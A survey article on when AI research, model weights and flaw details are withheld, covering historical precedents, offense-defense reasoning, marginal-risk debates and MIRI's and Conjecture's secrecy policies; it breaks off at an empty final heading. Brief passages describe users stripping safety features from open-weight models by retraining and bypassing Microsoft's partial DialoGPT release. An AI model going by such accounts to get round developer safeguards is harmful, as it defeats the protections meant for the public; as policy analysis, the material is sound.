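# Withholding Risky AI Research and Models, and Restricting Facial Recognition and Armed Robots

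## What is being held back, and why the question arose

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes withhold a research finding, a trained model or the details of a security flaw because someone could use it to do harm, and governments sometimes require them to. Governments, cities and companies also forbid particular uses of AI, especially facial recognition by police and weapons mounted on robots. Research in other fields was restricted earlier. Physicists withheld papers on nuclear fission in 1940, and American officials tried to slow the publication of cryptography research in the 1970s. But AI research had an unusually strong custom of open publication, and sustained discussion in the field about limiting it began only around 2018.

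The usual term for this worry, "information hazard," comes from the philosopher Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or lets someone cause it. The definition excludes harm from lies and errors. Much of the information at issue is also dual use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that AI is dual use in two ways, because people can use one system for both good and bad ends and can also rework a system built only for good ends to serve bad ones.

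### Knowledge, artefacts and uses

A restriction can fall on knowledge, on an artefact or on a use, and it works quite differently in each case.

Knowledge here means a paper, a method or the existence of a flaw. Bostrom uses the fission bomb to distinguish two kinds of hazard. He calls a blueprint for the weapon a data hazard, because the danger lies in the specifics. The general idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb is an idea hazard, because a capable developer may need nothing more to work out the details. Even a demonstration that something is possible helps imitators, who then know that their effort will not be wasted. Nobody can take back such an idea once it is in print, because readers remember it and pass it on.

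An artefact is a thing someone can run or copy: code, a dataset or, most importantly, model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without its developer. Shevlane observes that weights are both information and a tool, and that a developer can let people use the tool through a controlled service while keeping the information, an arrangement Shevlane calls structured access. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-3. Approved users sent text to the model over the internet and got text back, while the weights stayed on servers that the users could not reach. Under structured access, the developer can watch for abuse, shut out a user who breaks the rules, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

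Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it until the safety features are gone. Restricting access works only before release, because afterwards the weights are about as hard to recall as an idea. Partial release tends to work badly too. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive replies, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Some users could not run it at all, while others found substitute code online and could use it in full. Shevlane sees this as a general difficulty with "how to" information, because no amount of it enables only the good applications.

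A ban on using a technology for some purpose leaves the technology itself available. Several American cities have forbidden their police to use facial recognition, although the methods are public and companies sell the software. Such a ban can work because it binds a known body that answers to the law, but it doesn't stop a stalker from using the same software. Similarly, a rule against arming robots can bind a manufacturer or a police force without making the robot, or the knowledge of how to build one, secret.

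### The custom of openness and the turn of 2018

By the late 2010s researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from experience, routinely posted their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, and often shared their code as well. Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings AI companies together with outside groups, counts the move to open outlets among the field's major successes because it went against heavy pressure to publish in closed journals. To show how strongly researchers valued openness, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that would charge readers, and the conferences that had begun to demand code and data along with papers.

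There were good reasons for the custom of publishing openly. Open papers let researchers build on one another's work and catch one another's errors, and they spread the benefits beyond a few rich laboratories. They also let outsiders see what those laboratories are doing. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) distinguishes this last benefit from the question of whether publication helps attackers more than defenders.

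AI researchers did not always follow the principle of openness. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that few laboratories always published systems that others could run, and that many papers lacked the detail needed to replicate them easily. When researchers did hold something back, they usually did so for commercial reasons or because they feared rivals would get to the next result first. In 2018, the reason given for withholding work changed.

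In February 2018, twenty-six authors from universities, think tanks, civil society and OpenAI published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report that grew out of a workshop in Oxford. It argued that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible. For instance, a criminal could automate the tailored emails that trick people into giving up passwords, which had until then taken human labour for each victim. If so, publishing every new capability by default would also give attackers better tools. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should delay some findings, or not publish them at all.

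It put forward several mechanisms for study. In one, pre-publication risk assessment, researchers would consider what would happen if a capability became widely available, and use the answer to decide how much to release. Reproducing an achievement from a vague description takes a great deal of skill. Working from pseudocode takes less, and working from a trained model with source code and a tutorial takes very little. Each reduction in openness therefore shuts out some abusers but also slows legitimate work. Its example was software that imitates a particular person's voice, which is useful both to fraudsters and to people who test defences against fraud.

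Another proposal was to share hazardous results only among trusted organisations. Members might have to show that they had sound security routines or accept inspections by other members, and the group could publish the results later if it found no harm in doing so. The report suggested this for AI methods of finding software weaknesses, because defenders need these methods but releasing them widely would be harmful. It also described "central access", in which customers use a capability on a provider's machines and never see the underlying code. This is essentially the structured access that Shevlane's chapter described four years later. The report noted that a user might reconstruct the model by querying it often enough, and that power would become concentrated among the providers. Some people at the workshop thought this concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI.

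Brundage and colleagues offered all of this as questions for research and did not recommend a policy. They doubted that limits on the spread of code could fully succeed, because compliance would be imperfect and well-funded adversaries could steal the code. They also noted that a company could easily cite the risk of misuse when its real concern was competition, and asked anyone who restricted publication to give their reasons in public.

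The disagreement that followed was partly about how much research to withhold. In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*, Brent Hecht of Northwestern University said researchers should still publish potentially harmful work but discuss policies or technologies that might reduce the harm. Jack Clark of OpenAI and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who both co-wrote the report, wanted to withhold such work in rare cases. Scharre's test was whether a finding was hard to discover but easy to reproduce. Clark acknowledged that selective openness would set research back but thought it was worth it. The question soon arose in practice, when OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it would not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2.

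### Fission, cryptography and influenza

Other sciences had been here before. The earliest of the three cases below is also the one in which secrecy held longest.

American physicists learned in January 1939 that neutrons can split the uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that German scientists would use the discovery to build a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the plan that Szilard and his friends proposed to their colleagues. Physicists would submit papers as usual to secure the credit, journals would delay printing them, and manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists agreed, as did Enrico Fermi, reluctantly, after first responding "Nuts!" Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, they feared for their priority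 and their funding, and a mistaken news release had led them to think that an American group had already announced their main result. The pact ended after a few weeks, when Joliot's team published an estimate on 22 April 1939 of how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. Physicists in Germany promptly wrote to their government about it.

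Censorship took hold in America the following year, as France fell. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him uranium papers that might need to be withheld, and a committee of scientists decided which ones to hold. The arrangement was voluntary. Smyth's official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June.

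By then some of the most valuable results were already being withheld at Szilard's urging. One was a paper by Louis Turner of Princeton that, without his realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later called plutonium. Another was a measurement by Fermi and Herbert Anderson showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured the same quantity, got it wrong, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publication of the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is speculation, but the mechanism is specific enough to take seriously. The case also fits Bostrom's distinction rather well, because the carbon measurement was still worth withholding even though the idea of an explosive chain reaction had been in the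 press since February 1939.

Breit's arrangement was still nominally in force in June 1945. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues had submitted two letters on the discovery of plutonium in January and March 1941. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) traces the correspondence that preceded their publication in April 1946, five years late. But according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear topics had vanished from foreign journals, concluded that the West was building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Bostrom warns of this effect, in which an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment learns that the secret is worth having.

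Secrecy was less successful in cryptography, the science of codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published methods that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that makes and breaks codes, regarded as classified, although the two men had used no classified material. The next year an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineers' association hosting a symposium on such work, warning that the papers might break the law on arms exports. The NSA's director denied that the agency was behind the letter. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), Stanford's lawyer judged publication legal but advised against exposing students to possible prosecution, so Hellman presented their papers while they stood beside him on the stage, and the government took no action.

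Its formal powers achieved little more. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how the US Patent Office placed a secrecy order on an encryption device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee and threatened him with two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. The office withdrew the order within about two months, after public protest. By 1980, the Justice Department had concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional when applied to publications, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* (Technology's Stories).

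A voluntary system remained, in which authors could send manuscripts to the NSA for comment while a journal considered them. By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. The system lasted about a decade and then, in the words of the NSA director who set it up, "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Wallerstein doubted that it would transfer easily to other subjects. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year, and one agency expert enough to judge them all. Machine learning in 2018 was a far larger field and had no such agency. Brundage and colleagues regarded export controls on cryptography as an example to avoid, or at least to follow very cautiously.

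The influenza dispute was shorter. In 2011 two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. That December a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers were in print with their methods by the end of June, about half a year after the board's request. Disputes over publishing risky biology continued. Partnership on AI points out that in 2018 a journal published a paper on how to synthesise horsepox, over the objections of microbiologists who feared that someone could use it to bring back smallpox.

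## Weighing publication against misuse

The disputes over fission, cryptography and influenza were all about whether publication would help people cause harm more than it would help people prevent it. Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then both at Oxford, broke that question into parts in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Their analysis deals mainly with deliberate misuse and leaves out the ordinary benefits of science, so a paper that helps attackers on balance might still be worth publishing for other reasons.

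### What attackers and defenders gain

Publication changes little if attackers would have got the knowledge anyway. They might get it from one another, or discover it themselves if enough expertise and computing power exist outside the research community. Researchers often add that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept this as a reason to publish. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Restraint cannot work if every group publishes because another one would.

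Published research helps attackers only if they read it and can use it. Some never read research papers, and others lack the money, equipment or know-how to apply them. Research meant for defence can also help attackers, since someone who can study a system for detecting fake text can practise evading it.

These points imply that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The range depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight helps very capable groups that had almost reached it themselves. Code matters more to less skilled people, because experts can rebuild it from the paper, and model weights matter most to people who can't afford to train a model. A laboratory can therefore decide separately whether to release the insight, the code and the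 weights.

The same two questions apply to defenders: do they already know about the danger, and can they act on a warning? A warning helps a lot when a system has many hidden weaknesses, but very little when there is only one way to abuse it and that way is obvious. It also matters how many people will start work on a remedy once they hear of the problem, whether an effective remedy exists, and how easily it spreads. Changing a website's code once for all its users is much easier than getting millions of people to change their habits.

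### Why software flaws are an unusual case

Computer security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw first and the public later, often after 90 days. The factors above explain why this tends to work. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Secrecy would protect nobody if attackers found the flaw themselves, and they have a fair chance of doing so because software has a constant supply of flaws and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

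Other fields don't have these advantages. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system in each building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. In nuclear engineering, publication favors attackers even more, since plans for a uranium centrifuge don't help anyone build a shelter.

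Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI research is closer to the locks than to the software. They give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, and nobody can change that habit or would want to. Software that detects fake speech might help, but someone would have to run it on private calls, pay for it and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems against a detector. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that the articles left after a detector had filtered them were harder to detect, unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. The defenders are sometimes companies such as Facebook, which have so many AI researchers that they are the most likely to make the discovery without anyone else publishing it.

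They tentatively conclude from this that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. The argument is conceptual, and its examples are the text and voice generators of 2020. AI models have since become much better at finding software flaws, and fixes for those flaws do spread well, which weakens the case somewhat. But a patch repairs only one flaw, while anyone who has the model can keep looking for others. It may therefore be right to disclose the flaws a model finds but wrong to release the model itself.

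### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose a laboratory discovers a method of attack. Once attackers know it, they cause 10 units of harm a month. Defenders who learn of it need three months to prepare, and harm then falls to 4 units a month. At the end of month 6, a rival publishes the same method. The laboratory can publish at once, withhold the method from everyone, or tell defenders privately at the start and leave publication to the rival.

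Over twelve months, publishing at once causes 10 units of harm a month for three months and 4 a month for the next nine, or 66 in total. Withholding causes no harm for six months, then 10 units a month for three months and 4 a month for the last three, or 42 in total. If the laboratory tells defenders first, they are ready before attackers learn anything, so the harm is 4 units a month for the last six months, or 24 in total.

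| Situation | Publish at once | Withhold | Tell defenders first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers learn only from publication | 66 | 42 | 24 |
| Attackers already know the method | 66 | 102 | 66 |
| No defence exists | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Defenders have a complete fix after three months | 30 | 30 | 0 |

If attackers already know the method, withholding is the worst choice, because it leaves defenders unaware for six months of an attack they could have made less harmful. If no defence exists, a warning is useless, and withholding delays the harm by six months.

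The last row resembles a software flaw. Withholding saves nothing there because it only delays the same three bad months, so even a small chance that attackers already know the method makes disclosure the better choice. In the first row, withholding saves 24 units because the defence is only partial and every month without the attack is a gain.

A laboratory will rarely know which of the first two rows applies. If the chance that attackers already know is *p*, withholding has an expected loss of 42 + 60*p*, against 66 for publishing, so withholding is better only when *p* is below 0.4. Telling defenders first is never worse than withholding or publishing.

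The model leaves out several things that could change that result. A defender might leak the secret, and in the voice fraud case the defenders are everyone with a telephone, so they could not be warned privately. The model gives no value to the research that others would have built on the paper. It also treats attackers as a single group, counts effects for only one year, and assumes the rival's date is known, although the laboratory's own hints might bring it forward.

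The model also includes harm from the rival's publication, which Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude. If the rival also withheld, as it would under a field-wide rule, the harm from withholding would fall from 42 to 0 in the first row. In the second row it would rise from 102 to 120, because defenders would never find out. A field-wide rule is therefore better than withholding alone when attackers don't already have the secret, and worse when they do.

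### Openness and competition between developers

Openness also affects the development of AI as a whole, which a count of attacks over a year does not measure. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered the effects of releasing code and publishing algorithms and ideas as promptly as possible. He expected modest short-run benefits. Software and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so more people would use them, but much was already public.

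Over a period long enough for new research, openness also affects incentives. Companies might invest less if rivals could copy their ideas at once. But they can still profit from being first or from selling related services, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom was unsure whether a general rule of openness would speed up or slow down AI progress, but thought one laboratory's voluntary openness would probably speed it up. He judged faster progress beneficial on balance over these periods. He made an exception for things like the code for autonomous weapons, but noted that basic research can rarely be sorted by application.

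He was worried about the long run, and about AI that far exceeds human abilities. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front. Suppose making such a system safe takes six more months after the rest is finished. A developer with a long lead can do that work and stay ahead, but in a close race the delay would let someone less careful take the lead. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will skip the safety work. The same problem arises if safety measures make a system slower or less capable.

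Bostrom uses six months only as an illustration, but actual leads are not far from that. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tests. A six-month pause would use up most or all of that lead. However, the tests cover only one kind of ability, and they don't show how much of the catching up was due to openness.

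There are also long-run arguments for openness. Openness makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI to itself. It also lets outsiders check a developer's safety work, which Bostrom thinks is especially useful because people can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. Developers who expect to share in a rival's success also have less reason to race. Bostrom still considers losing the option to pause an important drawback. He adds that whether openness is better overall depends on whose interests count. Someone who gives priority to people alive today has a stronger reason to want AI soon, and therefore to favour openness.

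Bostrom saw a problem with a laboratory publishing freely now and planning to stop when systems become dangerous. If the laboratory can stop sharing whenever it likes, its present openness does not guarantee that it will share later, and that guarantee was one of the main reasons to want openness. He was more confident about openness on safety techniques, which seemed to him "unambiguously good" as long as it did not reveal much else, and he generally welcomed openness about a developer's goals and governance.

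### Marginal risk

A more careful version of the argument that attackers can get something anyway has shaped the debate over open-weight models since 2024. It is based on marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A model that explains how a disease spreads adds little risk if an encyclopaedia explains it equally well.

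In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. The analyst names a specific threat and the people behind it, then establishes how much of that harm already happens without open models and what defences exist. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, asks how hard the added harm would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They considered those six insufficient to show an increase in risk, but did not call them wrong. Some of the co-authors worked for organisations that release open models, including Meta and EleutherAI, but the procedure did not always favour openness.

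They applied it to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had long had such tools, defenders could use the new ones too, and there was no known case of criminals successfully using an open model this way. They judged the marginal risk high for sexual images made without a person's consent. People were already using open image models to produce them in vast numbers. Users could adapt a model to depict a particular person and run it on an ordinary laptop, where no safeguard added by the developer could stop them.

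Any such assessment depends on how risks are compared. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. The harder choice is whether to compare a new model with a world that had no modern AI or with the riskiest model already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) warns that under the second approach, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. For example, if ten releases each raised the risk by 5% over the one before, together they would raise it by 63%.

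Some AI companies have built the second comparison into their safety policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, read the policies of thirteen organisations and found that at least six, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, referred to competitors' models in this way, explicitly or by implication. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI had to conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

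The reasoning has some merit, since safeguards on one model may achieve little if a terrorist can already use another that has none. But Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the unguarded model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using the two together. The reasoning fails for accidents, such as bad medical advice, because more users of poorly guarded models means more people exposed. A company may also misjudge a competitor's safeguards, which it can't fully see. And if each company measures itself against the least careful one, that company sets the standard for all of them.

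The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges the danger of "risk creep" but notes that a fixed standard could put developers at a disadvantage when others proceed with weaker safeguards. OpenAI faced this dilemma with its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company released the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

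The more recent *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, tries to keep the comparison while limiting the drift. It recommends the most intensive testing for an open model that surpasses the best closed ones and much lighter checks for one well below them. It also recommends that developers judge a model by what a well-resourced team could get out of it through retraining, since such a team could strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Developers would also review periodically whether many small increases have added up to a large one. This review seems the right fix, because a marginal comparison can show whether one release matters but does not track the total.

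### Three disagreements, and the trouble with forecasts

People who share this vocabulary can still reach opposite conclusions. Whittlestone and Ovadya attribute much of the disagreement to three kinds of belief. The first is about how bad the risks are, including the risks of withholding, which may leave control of AI to a few rich research groups and countries. The second is about whether withholding works. A critic may accept that a tool is dangerous but think a delay is futile because someone else will build it, while a supporter expects defenders to use the time to prepare. The third is about future need. If far more dangerous systems are coming soon, it makes sense to practise careful publication now, even when today's systems pose little danger.

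Separating these questions helps because each calls for different evidence. Interviews with fraud investigators might settle how dangerous a voice generator is, but they reveal little about how soon a rival will release one. Whittlestone and Ovadya also observe that a fair and settled process for publication decisions would partly address the worry about power, because a laboratory could less easily cite misuse as an excuse to keep its advances to itself. On the third question, events since 2019 have largely favoured those who wanted to prepare early. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023.

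A good deal of evidence supports the objection that nobody can forecast misuse well enough to base decisions on it. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, some critics replied that its text was too hard to control to be useful for propaganda. Within about a year, Shevlane and Dafoe noted that newer models had begun to overcome that weakness, for instance by writing an article to fit a given headline. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having determined whether it had crossed the company's threshold for stricter protection.

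Researchers have tried to make the forecasts more rigorous. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from how often a type of attack has happened without AI, breaks the attack into steps, and has specialists review the estimates before adding the effect of AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for particular crimes, such as ransomware attacks on small companies. The method opens its assumptions to criticism, but it depends heavily on expert judgement. It will deserve more trust once someone has compared its estimates with what attackers later did.

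But publishing by default also relies on a forecast, that misuse will be mild or that defenders will keep up, so poor forecasting doesn't support that policy. The critics of 2019 went wrong by predicting too little harm. A decision may also need only a rough forecast. In the invented example, the laboratory only had to judge whether the chance that attackers already knew was above or below 40%, and it didn't need even that if it could warn defenders privately. Anthropic applied the stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 before it was certain they were needed, kept investigating, and could relax them later if they proved unnecessary.

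Doubt doesn't always favour withholding. A laboratory can publish later but can't undo publication, yet if attackers already have the knowledge, withholding it makes defenders lose time they can't recover. This objection to withholding is strongest where there is no one to warn in private and no way to tell what attackers know. The voice generator is such a case, and an analyst may be able to do little more than guess whether withholding it is the better choice.

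Analysts can always state what their forecasts depend on. When Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding to be low in 2024, they said they were assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. After the jumps of April 2026, anyone who had relied on their judgement could see that the last assumption needed rechecking.

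## Keeping research results unpublished

Most research groups publish a paper unless someone objects. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

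MIRI works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, gave the reasons for the rule and listed the drawbacks he expected.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

The rule mainly covered a programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a computer adjusts a model's weights in many small steps to reduce its errors. This works well, but people cannot explain much of what the model has learned. MIRI wanted a different foundation for AI that people could understand and direct from the start.

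Soares worried that success might also help others build more powerful AI, and used two comparisons to show why this was hard to predict. Interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, protects against rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster. If MIRI's results turned out like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but researchers relied on it to discover the methods that can. Results of that kind might speed up the technology that MIRI wanted time to make safe. Soares could not tell in advance which kind MIRI would find, and an idea's consequences might take five or ten years to appear. He therefore favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

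He accepted that this argument is weaker if very powerful AI is close, because a new theory would then have little time to influence how people build it. Many of his colleagues thought it plausible that such AI was close, but he did not want a policy that was safe only if they were right.

Another reason for the new rule was that researchers who expected to publish tended to avoid ideas whose implications they had not yet checked. MIRI had experimented with closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside, and people reported that they thought more freely there. Under the rule, they could share an idea with colleagues immediately and wait to consider its dangers until they wanted to share it more widely. The evidence is thin, since it consists of a small group's reports about its own thinking, but the effect is easy to believe.

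Soares also thought outsiders would lose little. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which were far less useful to other physicists than the few equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them. MIRI was also in a hurry, and writing up half-formed ideas takes time.

Only the first of these reasons is about an information hazard. The others would justify working in private even if the research were harmless, so the rule doesn't show that MIRI had found anything dangerous.

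Soares expected the rule to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, would get less outside criticism, and would give donors less to judge it by. The longer MIRI waited to publish a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they would be to waste effort rediscovering it. He still expected the rule to speed up MIRI's research overall.

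### What became of the programme

The project stopped being MIRI's main effort within about two years. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing on it. Progress had been too slow, and Soares did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some of the staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work.

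MIRI also kept most of its other research private by default. It published some theory, such as Cartesian frames, a new way to describe an agent and its surroundings, but warned that its public work was not representative of its research overall. In 2023 it changed direction again and put policy and public communication ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

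The fundraising difficulty that Soares had predicted hardly appeared. Donors gave MIRI more than $6 million in 2020, enough for it to skip its usual winter fundraiser, although about two-thirds of the money came from a single foundation, Open Philanthropy.

The failure is weak evidence against secrecy, because ambitious research often fails and nobody can say whether this programme would have gone faster if it had been done openly. But secrecy made the failure much less useful to everyone else. The 2020 update only outlines the work, so outside researchers can't judge which of Soares's three explanations is right or avoid repeating the same mistakes. A failed approach would also seem safer to publish than a successful one, though Soares and others still had some hope for the theory. And since the results stayed private, outsiders can't tell whether withholding them prevented any harm.

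### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

MIRI's announcement set a default but said little about procedure. Conjecture, a London start-up that also works on alignment, set out a procedure in its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022). The policy covers only information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Examples include code that trains models faster and theories that lead to such code. The policy also covers the fact that Conjecture is using, or is interested in, a technique that others have already published, because revealing it would draw attention to the technique.

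Conjecture assigns each project to one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before it moves down a level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Everyone on the project, and the coordinator |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as another alignment organisation | Everyone on the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody, as there is no lower level |

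The coordinator is the chief executive, Connor Leahy, who has access to every secret. Anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. Any new project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities should start as a secret. A member who wants to let another person in first asks the project leader, then gives the other members a chance to object. Leahy settles any dispute. Staff are supposed to share secrets aloud and avoid writing them down. Conjecture dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior leaders, but promises leniency for honest mistakes.

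When Conjecture posted the policy on the forum LessWrong, it explained the short lists with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently of one another, which isn't quite true, but it shows why a company can't safely share every secret with all its staff.

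Readers of the forum were mostly worried about how secrets would be lifted. One objected that consensus decisions are slow and that waiting for outside advisers could delay them from days to months. The same reader thought Leahy would struggle to plan if nobody else knew all the secrets, and proposed giving a second person full access and setting deadlines for the coordinator's answers. Another pointed out that a secret becomes harder to lift as more people learn it, because each of them gains a veto. Conjecture's own arithmetic also applies here. If each member of a project has a 90% chance of agreeing to open it up, a group of five will all agree 59% of the time, and a group of ten only 35%.

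It is therefore much easier to make a project secret at Conjecture than to release it. This is deliberate, since the company can't take back what it has published. But it makes needless secrecy likely, and the policy does little to correct for that. The policy specifies in great detail who decides, but apart from its few examples, it gives almost no guidance on how to weigh a finding's dangers against its uses.

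Conjecture published the policy so that others could hold the company to it and organisations with similar rules could work together more easily. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) expected that most AI companies had similar policies but kept them private.

### Review before publication

Few universities or conferences could work under rules like these. Others have tried to keep publication the norm while catching the occasional paper that needs more care. In March 2019, soon after OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2, Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner where guests played the review board of an imaginary technology company. They had to decide whether to publish a hypothetical breakthrough, such as a new way to generate video or find software flaws automatically.

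Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report on this exercise and a similar one in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* Withholding results at one laboratory might delay similar research by only a few months or years, so a board should ask what anyone could do to prepare in that time. Many participants thought it easier to change a risky project at the design stage than to suppress its results later. In an informal survey of 20 researchers, some favoured openness in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and others favoured sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricted openness at all, it should have common standards instead of leaving each organisation to invent its own.

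Two years later, Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations. It recommended that individual researchers report more in their papers and make discussing harmful consequences a normal part of their work. A paper should explain what it contributes and why, consider how people might use it, and state how much computing power the work took. Stating the computing power helps others replicate the work and indicates which attackers could afford to copy it. The discussion should be proportionate to the advance, so a small improvement needs only a sentence and a citation.

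Two recommendations were for the heads of laboratories and research groups to review possible harms early, while a project can still change, and to commend researchers who point out risks. Otherwise people have good reason to keep quiet, because they can lose a publication or a grant by giving a warning.

The last two were for conferences and journals. Peer reviewers should judge how well authors have thought about the consequences of their work, much as they judge whether authors know the earlier literature. A separate panel with wider expertise should then decide what to do about any dangerous paper, such as removing some details, releasing the work in stages, or giving the code only to vetted people. Partnership on AI wanted a separate panel because judging a paper's dangers takes different expertise from judging its scientific merit. It warned against relying only on the risks that authors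 describe, since authors who fear rejection may hide the serious ones. It also noted that a careful description of possible misuse could serve as a plan for someone with bad intentions, and suggested that conferences could require the discussion for review but cut parts of it before publication.

Conferences have some power to keep results unpublished. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the two or three largest AI conferences, required authors to discuss the wider impact of their work and rejected four papers on ethical grounds. But researchers can post rejected papers online, and companies often announce results without submitting them to a conference.

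### What researchers told a survey

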